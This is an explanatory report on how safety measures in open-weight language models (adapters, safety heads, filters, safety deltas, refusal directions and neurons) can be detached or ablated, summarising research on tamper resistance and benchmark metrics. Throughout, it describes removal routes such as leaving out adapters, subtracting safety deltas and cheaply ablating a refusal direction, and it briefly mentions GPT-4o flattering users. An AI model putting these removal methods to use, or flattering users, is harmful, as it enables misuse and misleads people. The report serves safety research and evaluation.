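# Detachable safety components in open-weight AI models and how easily they are removed

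## Where the safety of a released model can sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually train such a model to decline harmful requests, and some publish extra safety tools alongside it. Some of these measures are detachable safety components, which sit in parameters or code that a user can leave out while the rest of the model still works. Others are part of the same parameters the model uses for everything else. Whoever downloads the files decides which parts run, so the form of a safety measure matters much more than it would for a model available only through a company's website.

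### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units called neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these strengths by their usual name, weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone changes them. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular piece of text, so they differ with every prompt. A person can try to remove a safeguard by changing either the weights or the activations. An edit to the weights permanently changes the model file, while an edit to the activations has to be made again each time the model runs.

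Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has most of the final model's knowledge but does not reliably refuse requests. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, much of it through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice, in which developers fine-tune the model on example responses and then reward it for answers that people prefer.

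A refusal is a learned response, and the model's weights generally still contain the knowledge needed to answer the question. Anyone who has the weights can also run the kind of training that produced the refusal.

### What publication changes

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users access the model through a website or a programming interface. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) notes that this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. An open-weight model is distributed as a file, which nobody can recall once it has been released.

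*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish an improved version, but the old copies keep working and nobody has to switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, makes the same point about release as a whole. It notes that a company cannot reverse an open release, whereas it can still open a closed model later.

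Once a model's weights are released, rules about who may have access no longer bind anyone, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The developer also cannot control the model's inputs or outputs. The only protection left is whatever came with the download, and it lasts only as long as the user leaves it in place.

### From outside filter to missing knowledge

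The most separable safeguard is an outside filter, a separate program (often a small model itself) that checks the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The filter is part of the system. A release of weights publishes the model, so it leaves out much of the protection in a commercial chatbot. Developers can publish a filter too, and Casper and colleagues consider this valuable, though they call such tools trivial to disable. Concordia AI and Z.AI still see some use in them because they prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

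A safety head is more closely tied to the model. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and flags unsafe content, so it uses processing the model has already done. But the model can produce text without the head, and the software that runs both can ignore the flag.

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a network whose own weights stay frozen. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the network computes with W + BA instead of W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of thin matrices of width 16 holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A developer can train refusal into an adapter and ship it as a separate file. Without that file, the network computes with W alone, exactly as it did before the safety training.

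The developer can instead add BA into W once and publish only the sum. The safety training then has no separate file, but it still exists as a safety delta, the difference between the weights before and after safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning without an adapter also produces a delta, usually one that changes most of the network. Computing a delta requires both versions of the weights, and developers often publish a base model next to the safety-trained one.

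Refusal is even harder to separate when it depends on many redundant parts of the network, so that losing a few does not disable it. This is distributed safety, and it is still partly a goal. Standard safety training puts refusal into the same weights that handle grammar and arithmetic, but shared weights do not guarantee redundancy. Refusal may still depend on a few neurons, or on a refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose presence is associated with refusing a request. Only experiments can show how widely refusal is distributed in a given model.

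Pretraining data filtering leaves no safety component to remove, because the safety comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Developers exclude hazardous material, such as virology papers that could help someone misuse a pathogen, from the pretraining data. The model may then be willing to answer a hazardous question but not know how. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that a capability "that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". The user can still try to teach the model that capability or paste a relevant document into the prompt.

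This ordering ranks safeguards by how cleanly they can be removed, not by how well they work while in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, and a company that hosts its own model has good reason to run one.

### Four ways to lose a safeguard

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, defines tampering as changes to a model's weights or internal representations. This definition excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal and leave the model unchanged.

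The easiest way to remove a safety component is to leave it out, by running the model without its filter or safety head. This takes some knowledge of which file or line of software calls the component, but no knowledge of neural networks. Because the underlying model is unchanged, a developer could report excellent tamper resistance for the weights and still have no defense against a user who never turns the filter on. A user can leave out a separately shipped adapter in the same way.

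If the developer has merged a delta into the published weights, subtracting it restores the earlier weights. The arithmetic is trivial, but the remover must have the delta, either because the developer published it or because both versions of the weights are available. A delta may also contain more than safety training. The difference between a base model and its chat version includes everything the model learned in post-training, including how to follow instructions, so subtracting it returns the base model. Subtraction can remove safety training precisely only where that training was a separate stage.

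Ablation means switching off part of a network. Researchers do it to see which behaviour disappears, and a remover does it hoping to disable refusal. This route requires the most understanding, because the remover must know or find out where refusal sits in the network, though it requires much less once someone else has published the location. Ablation also needs no training run, which is why *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls tests that only try harmful fine-tuning incomplete. People who host a model themselves can manipulate its internal representations with far fewer resources and without changing the weights.

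Retraining does not require knowing which weights produce refusal. Someone who wants to remove refusal fine-tunes the model on examples of compliance, and the training procedure finds the weights to change. This takes suitable examples, hardware and a working familiarity with training software. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusal unintentionally. If the model never saw the hazardous material, retraining is the only one of these methods that could still work, and it would have to teach the subject from scratch.

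Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. Even when removing a model's safeguards takes more skill than ordinary users have, a professional team can do it and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download.

### How tests measure the loss

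The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It depends heavily on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define a common version for n requests with up to K attempts at each:

attack success rate = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge counts as a success) / n

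If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, or about 60% for 90 attempts, even though the model is no less safe on each attempt than on the first. The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues put harmful requests to three open-weight models in languages with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a language model that scored the content of the answers counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

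The StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, is an attempt to deal with this. A language model acts as judge. It decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

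Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. An answer with ratings of 4 and 5 scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875, and vacuous rambling scores close to zero even though it isn't a refusal. Souly and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings of 1,361 responses. On the same 0-to-1 scale, matching refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.484 on average, while their judge overstated it by 0.012. The score needs to be compared with a baseline from before the tampering. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.64 for Mistral-7B-Instruct as its developer released it, so less of a high score for that model after an attack is due to the attack than it seems.

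For retraining, researchers usually count fine-tuning steps. In one step the model processes a batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights slightly; the more steps a safeguard withstands before the harmful behaviour returns, the greater its tamper resistance. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough sizes: a few steps for ordinary refusal training, and hundreds for a model hardened by a method called TAR. Step counts are awkward to compare, because batches differ in size, and a large count can still be cheap. Thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. They also find that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent tests, by people other than a defence's authors, put the best at several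 hundred steps. (The units differ, which is part of the problem.)

A step count also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of residential safes, where a TL-15 grade means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim of tamper resistance likewise needs to specify the kind of attack as well as the number of steps.

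These measures mean little unless the model stays capable. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% in relative terms. When they removed that limit and searched only for the highest StrongREJECT score, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model scored as very dangerous on StrongREJECT but had lost most of what would make it useful to a criminal. The StrongREJECT judge rates how convincing an answer is, and a damaged model can presumably still give confident, detailed instructions that are wrong.

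The same omission makes defences look better than they are, because a test that measures only harmful output would count a model that produces gibberish as safe. Qi and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model hardened with TAR on a set of school mathematics problems had dropped from 74.4% to 4.8% before anyone attacked it. One general benchmark is a crude check on capability, but it is good enough to catch a wrecked model. In the *TamperBench* experiments, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on each of four other tests (instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding) fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases. However, a general benchmark does not establish that a tampered model has kept the particular skills that a dangerous task requires.

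## Safety add-ons and what their design implies once weights are public

Some safety add-ons leave the model they protect unchanged. Readers can tell what removing one does from its design and the developers' baseline scores, without attacking the model. Most of these add-ons come from researchers who mainly wanted to make safety easier to update and less damaging to the model's other abilities, rather than to defend against hostile users.

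### Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapters

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, tried to combine the advantages of separate guardrail models and safety training. A developer can update a guardrail model without changing the main model, but running it adds computation to every request. Safety training adds no computation at that stage, but it builds refusal into the same weights the model uses for everything else, so changing a safety policy means retraining the model.

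A design from a team at Apple starts with a frozen base model. A much smaller side network runs alongside it and takes as input the activations that every layer of the base model produces as it processes text. The side network passes nothing back, so the base model computes exactly what it would alone.

In its simplest use, the add-on is a safety head, which scores how safe the text is. Krishna and colleagues compared several designs, from a logistic regression on the base model's activations to a scaled-down copy of the base model with connections to every layer. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example as riskier than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the scaled-down copy scored 0.98 on hate speech, 0.93 on unsafe prompts, 0.93 on unsafe responses and 0.88 on detecting invented content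 in summaries. A standalone classifier of about the same size scored 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same tasks, respectively.

A standalone guardrail as large as the base model did no better than the side network on any of these four tests, though it did slightly better when the base was Mistral-7B or Gemma2-9B. It doubled the computation, while the side network added less than 1%. Much of the advantage comes from reusing the activations, since even the logistic regression scored 0.83 on invented content.

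The Apple team also trained side networks to change what the model writes. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by giving every candidate a number called a logit, which the softmax function converts into a probability. The adapter produces its own logits, and a weight λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two sets:

output probabilities = softmax[λ × base logits + (1 − λ) × adapter logits]

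Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives them logits of 3 and 1, and the adapter gives them 0 and 4. The probability of "Sure" is about 2% at λ = 0, 27% at λ = 0.5, and 88% at λ = 1. At λ = 1 the formula multiplies the adapter's logits by zero, so the output is exactly the base model's.

The best results came from using both parts together. The safety head judges each prompt and leaves λ at 1 if the prompt looks safe. If it looks unsafe, λ drops to a lower value, which was 0 in the main results. For this test Krishna and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, so that they could measure the adapters' own contribution. On its own, Zephyr had a StrongREJECT score of 0.58 and scored 7.07 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. With the adapters it scored 0.04 and 6.89. Ordinary safety training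 with LoRA also brought StrongREJECT down to 0.04, but MT-Bench fell to 6.37. (One of the team's earlier adapters had a low StrongREJECT score partly because it wrote poor answers. An MT-Bench score of 6.89 makes that an unlikely explanation here.)

Zephyr scores 0.58 on StrongREJECT and 7.07 on MT-Bench without the adapters, so anyone who downloads it and never loads them gets a model that is much less safe and slightly better at conversation than with them. λ was meant to give developers a convenient way to adjust the strength of the safety behaviour, but whoever runs the software sets it.

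### Gated adapters

Apple's adapters act on the model's output. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an adapter that works inside the network, with a gate that controls its strength. Where a weight matrix W would normally turn incoming activations h into Wh, the modified layer computes:

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

Here ΔW is a LoRA adapter trained for safety, and g is a number between 0 and 1. The frozen model, or backbone, first processes the prompt with the adapter off. A small gate network takes activations from three layers and outputs g, which should be near 0 for a harmless prompt and near 1 for a harmful one. The model then writes its whole answer with the adapter scaled by g. The developers trained the gate on about 262,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. They trained the adapter only on harmful prompts paired with safe responses, because harmless prompts should get the backbone's usual answer.

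On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CLEAR cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 32.25% to 0.50%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.06% to 73.46%, compared with 66.72% for a LoRA adapter that was always on. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.76% to 63.62%, so the gate must have been at least partly open on some of those questions. The model also refused 4.8% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 2.8%.

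*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that take images as well as text. Its gate can open partway through an answer, because a request that looks harmless may only become dangerous as the response develops. Before each token, a small classifier uses the model's latest activations to estimate whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate passes a threshold, the safety adapter switches on from the following token and stays on for eight steps, or longer if the threshold is passed again. The adapter was trained to break off and continue safely. While the gate is closed, each token comes from the frozen backbone's probabilities.

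SafeRI's gains are much smaller because the models it protects were already fairly safe. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average over five safety tests rose from 86.56 to 88.88, while the average over three general tests barely changed (67.85 to 67.64). When Ma and colleagues left the adapter on all the time, the safety average rose to 89.41, but the general average fell to 60.44.

### What detaching the add-on restores

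If g is 0, CLEAR's formula reduces to h′ = Wh, the calculation in the original model. Leaving out the adapter therefore raises the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.50% back to 32.25%. Most attacks still fail because the model has safety training in its own weights, which leaving out the adapter does not change. Without CLEAR, the model still refuses 88.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a separate test of refusals.

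The same reading works for any add-on whose developers froze the backbone and reported its score:

| Add-on | Backbone | Measure | Add-on running | Add-on left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | Zephyr-7B | StrongREJECT score | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| CLEAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HarmBench attack success | 0.50% | 32.25% |
| CLEAR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench attack success | 2.00% | 29.00% |
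| CLEAR | Gemma-2-2B-it | HarmBench attack success | 0.00% | 9.50% |
| SafeRI | Qwen3.5-9B | Average safety score (higher is safer) | 88.88 | 86.56 |

Detaching an add-on loses what the add-on supplied and no more. CLEAR gets all three of its backbones to 2% or below, so how bad removal is depends almost entirely on the backbone. A developer who relies on an add-on instead of training the backbone to refuse, as with Zephyr, has nothing left when it goes. (Some researchers turn the arrangement around and put hazardous knowledge in removable experts, so that leaving them out makes the model safer.)

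*CLEAR* also tests an attacker who alters activations inside the network. On Gemma-2-2B-it, small changes at three depths succeeded in 0.0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of cases against CLEAR, compared with 54.0%, 48.0% and 31.0% against an always-on adapter. An extra defence helped CLEAR by pulling activations back towards those typical of harmless prompts. I would not count this as tamper resistance for an open-weight release, because an attacker with that much access could hold the gate closed. The success rate would then return to the backbone's own, and the attacker would not need to search for the right change.

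### The size of a safety delta, and what merging changes

A LoRA delta of rank r, where r is the width of the two thin matrices, needs r × (d_in + d_out) numbers for a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. A rank-16 delta is therefore only about 0.8% of the size of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The share for a whole model is usually smaller because developers adapt only some of the matrices. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CLEAR trained 5.51 million parameters, or 0.07% of the backbone's 8.03 billion. About 2.1 million of the trained parameters are in the gate. At two bytes per parameter, the trained parameters take up 11 megabytes and the backbone takes up 16 gigabytes. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2026) reports safety rates of up to 99.6% from changing 0.2% of a model's parameters, so a very small delta can have a large effect on behaviour.

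How easily an adapter can be removed depends less on its size than on whether the delta is available separately. Once a developer has merged the adapter, someone who has only the sum W + BA cannot recover W and BA, because infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same sum. Subtracting the adapter requires either the adapter file or the earlier checkpoint W.

The delta matters to someone who already has W when people have trained the safer model further. Without that training, they could just run W. If the later training added T, the weights are now W + BA + T, and subtracting BA leaves W + T. The subtraction is exact, but the resulting model may not behave as expected from the arithmetic, because T was learned with BA in place.

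Merging a gated adapter into the weights fixes g at one value, although g is meant to vary from prompt to prompt. Fixing it at 1 leaves the adapter always on, which lowered Qwen3.5-9B's performance on general tests by about seven points in the SafeRI experiments. A developer who merges the adapter to make the safety training harder to detach therefore loses most of the gate's benefit.

### When the difference contains more than safety

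*Safe LoRA* (2024) uses the difference between a published base model and its chat version to protect models. It defines an "alignment matrix" for each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The method needs no training data, only the two sets of weights. After someone fine-tunes the chat model with LoRA, Safe LoRA compares each layer's update with a version projected onto the directions in V. Where the two differ too much, it keeps the projected version. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied the correction to every adapted layer. The corrected model's average harmfulness score was 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

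V also holds the instruction tuning, though, as *Safe LoRA* notes. Subtracting all of V leaves the base model, which may continue a question with more questions, since a document could plausibly go on that way. Someone who wants a useful assistant without refusals would then have to train it to follow instructions again. By contrast, leaving CLEAR off Llama-3-8B-Instruct doesn't affect its ability to follow instructions, because the backbone is already a finished chat model.

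Someone trying to remove the safety training would benefit more from finding the safety part of V and subtracting only that, but the evidence suggests that this is difficult. In experiments on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found that safety is highly entangled with the parts of the weights involved in general learning. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, accordingly treats the idea that safety can be separated from capability as an assumption for users to test.

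Methods that restore safety using the difference between a model's aligned and base checkpoints have had mixed results. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on data in which 5% of the examples were unsafe, then tested several repairs. Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B from 48.85% to 4.04%, but it did not help on Llama-3.2-3B, where the rate was 62.12% with the repair and 60.58% without it. The paper's own method also uses this difference, but it gradually shrinks suspect parts of the update instead of removing them, and it brought the rate below 2% on both models.

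Another repair in the same comparison, RESTA, adds a safety vector back into the weights. It lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-3B to 5.19%, but instruction-following fell from 82.96% to 66.47%, below the 73.57% the model scored before any fine-tuning. A vector that contained only safety should not have done that much damage. These experiments tested repair, so they do not directly measure what an attacker could achieve by subtracting a safety vector. But an attacker who subtracted a similarly impure vector would probably damage the model as well.

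### Why developers want separable safety

There are still good reasons to build safety as a separate component. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe LoRA adapters as safety patches that a developer can train on refusals alone. When they trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals, the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set fell from 18.30% to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 9.34. Models trained this way also often refused harmless requests. With a LoRA adapter, the jailbreak rate fell to 0.45% and MMLU only to 53.49. The adapter caused a larger drop in MMLU on Mistral-7B, from 56.81 to 53.36.

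Developers can also add patches one after another as testers discover new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one more group in each round. The WildJailbreak success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%, while the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2 to 70.2.

Their explanation is that the patch mostly changes directions that the original weights use little, so the two interfere little. This is compatible with the finding of Ponkshe et al., because a patch trained separately on refusals may be nearly independent of the model under it even if the model's existing safety training is thoroughly mixed with everything else. The independence is a drawback for an open release, because if adding a patch hardly affects the model's abilities, neither does removing it.

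Developers also make safety add-ons to repair fine-tuned models. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, and this can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) introduced an adapter that a developer can make once for a model family and reuse after each round of fine-tuning. They slightly degraded the safety of a copy of the model, then trained a LoRA adapter to make the copy behave like the safe original again. They kept the adapter only in the layers that responded most to harmful prompts. To attach it to a newly fine-tuned model, they adjust only one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength there.

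In one case, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails harmful prompts from 38.08% to 56.43%, and the adapter lowered it to 34.85%. Accuracy on the reviews was 95.87% without the adapter and 96.56% with it. The adapter reduced the attack success rate less for Llama-3-8B, by an average of 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the task.

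Someone who detached this adapter would get 56.43% rather than the original model's 38.08%, because the backbone is now the fine-tuned model, which is already less safe. A model's safety without the add-on can therefore get worse over time, even if the add-on keeps the measured score looking good.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for fine-tuned models that are already in circulation and whose training the repair's developer did not control. The method runs a small set of prompts through the fine-tuned model and records its average activations at each layer. A hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, uses this record to produce a side network tailored to that model. The side network is about 3 to 4% of the model's size and judges whether each prompt is harmful. Prompts it judges harmful get a refusal, and the rest go to the fine-tuned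 model, which answers as it would without the side network.

On Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, this repair cut harmful response rates from 19–31% to below 1% for every fine-tuned version held out of the hypernetwork's training. Task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. Aliev and colleagues count it as an advantage that the repair leaves the deployed weights unchanged. This is sensible for a company that wants to keep a working model intact, but it also means that the less safe model remains complete and can be run without the side network.

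All these benefits depend on the deployer controlling how the model is run. A company that hosts a model can install a new patch on its servers the day a jailbreak appears, and its customers cannot set λ or hold a gate closed. The developer of an open-weight model can publish the same patch, but each user decides whether to install it, just as users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety checker. Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models because users can disable them easily.

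The deployer may not be the original developer. A hospital might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its records and offer it to staff through an internal website. The hospital wants the model to stay safe and controls the software, so it could use SafeGene or HyperSafe to protect against the side effects of its fine-tuning. Neither would stop someone else from downloading the same weights and using them without the protection.

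## Ablation studies of how little of a model refusal depends on

Most open-weight models have no detachable safety component, because ordinary safety training changes the model's own weights. But refusal may depend on such a small part of the model that someone could disable that part and keep the rest working. In that case, ordinary safety training would offer little more protection than an adapter that ships separately.

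### What an ablation study can establish

In an ablation study, researchers switch off one part of a model and compare its refusals before and after. The part may be a set of weights, a neuron, a direction in the activations, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) sets chosen features to zero to isolate what they contribute to refusal.

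A convincing ablation study needs both the usual check on general ability and a comparison with removing random parts of the same size. If refusal disappears, general ability survives, and random removal has no similar effect, then refusal depended on the removed part, at least in that model and for the requests tested.

If removing part of a model stops it from refusing, then refusal depends on that part, but the model's safety isn't necessarily stored there. The model may still recognize harmful requests, just as a smoke alarm's sensor still detects smoke after the wire to its siren is cut. If the model keeps refusing, the result is even harder to interpret, because the researchers may have picked the wrong part or another part may have taken over.

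### Separating safety from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the smallest part of a model that mattered for safety and for nothing else. They studied two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One set of examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and another paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each weight, they estimated how much the model's predictions on each set would change if that weight were zero. They then kept the weights that ranked high for safety and struck out any that also ranked high for general use:

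safety-critical weights = (top weights for safety) minus (top weights for general ability)

The paper calls these weights "neurons", although each is a single entry in a weight matrix, not a whole processing unit. Wei and colleagues ran a similar analysis on ranks, the components that add up to a weight matrix, and kept only the part of the safety components at right angles to those that mattered for general ability.

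Removing less than 3% of the neurons raised the attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks had a similar effect. One such edit raised the success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58.

The separation step was essential to preserving the models' general ability. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and removed the neurons that ranked highest for safety, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the single most important safety rank lowered accuracy to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer four. Some overlap between safety and general ability makes sense, because a model has to understand a request and write a coherent sentence to refuse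 it.

The main result is also a little less impressive when compared with the guessing baseline, since a model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 has lost about two-fifths of its margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal phrases, which tends to overstate harm. The safety-critical weights were sparse, but 3% of 7 billion is still about 200 million, far more than the 5.51 million parameters in CLEAR's add-on.

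In the same study, many parts of the model carried information about harm without being solely responsible for refusal, which illustrates why ablation is more informative than looking for parts that respond to harm. More than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's attention heads, which move information between words, could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads was consistently less effective at disabling refusal than removing the isolated neurons.

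### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga in a response that described yoga as potentially dangerous.

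A small edit to the weights makes the removal permanent. The edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs under $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Removing the direction left general ability mostly intact. In the largest model from each of five families, the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Removing the direction therefore has slightly more side effects than leaving out an adapter.

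The edit worked better on some models than on others. When both models had their default system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, the success rate on HarmBench requests was 79.2% for Qwen 7B but only 22.6% for Llama-2 7B. Without the system prompt, Llama-2 7B's rate rose to 79.9%. Someone running the model privately can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open release. Still, the gap between Llama-2 7B's two rates suggests that the model kept some capacity to refuse after the edit.

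Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an "existence proof" of such a direction. They do not claim to know what it represents, which could be harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

### Several directions, but little redundancy

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference between averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole cones of directions that affect refusal. A cone consists of every combination

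r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are basis directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative (at least one is positive). The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, although larger Qwen models coped better with the extra dimensions.

Perpendicular refusal directions are not necessarily separate safeguards. Removing one leaves the others unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction had to leave the other's strength almost unchanged throughout the network. Several directions passed. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together disabled refusal more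 thoroughly, which is evidence that they affect different mechanisms.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of tasks the model cannot perform. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. A single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, turning 69.5 to 87.1% of previous refusals into non-refusals, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues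 conclude that the categories share a common core, with additional features that affect the style and subject of a refusal.

Although refusal has several components, Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that removing a single direction sharply increased the attack success rate in all four models they tested. They call such refusal "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance, and they propose a training method to make refusal more redundant. They also found that six types of jailbreak all weakened this direction, by up to 83%, so prompts that look very different may exploit the same weakness.

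With a simple threshold, several directions could each trigger refusal, yet losing one could prevent it. Suppose a model refuses when its signals add up to at least 6, and a harmful request produces signals of 4, 2 and 1. The total is 7, so the model refuses. Losing the first signal leaves 3, and the model complies. On a harmless request, boosting any one of the signals by 6 would cause a refusal. Real models are more complicated, but the example illustrates why the number of refusal directions is a poor measure of redundancy, which requires the remaining signals to be strong enough to cause refusal when one is lost.

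Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that one neuron can control refusal in each of seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They also report that in the four base models they could check, this neuron already responded to harmful requests before safety training.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B by their importance for safety and switched off the top 50. This changed the wording of the responses but did not produce harmful content, and it made one refusal about suicide firmer. The single-neuron study also included Qwen3-4B among its seven models, but the two studies selected neurons and intervened on them differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Their different results on the same model do mean that a failed ablation of 50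 neurons is weak evidence that refusal is widely distributed. Backup features could also explain a failed ablation. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier refusal features.

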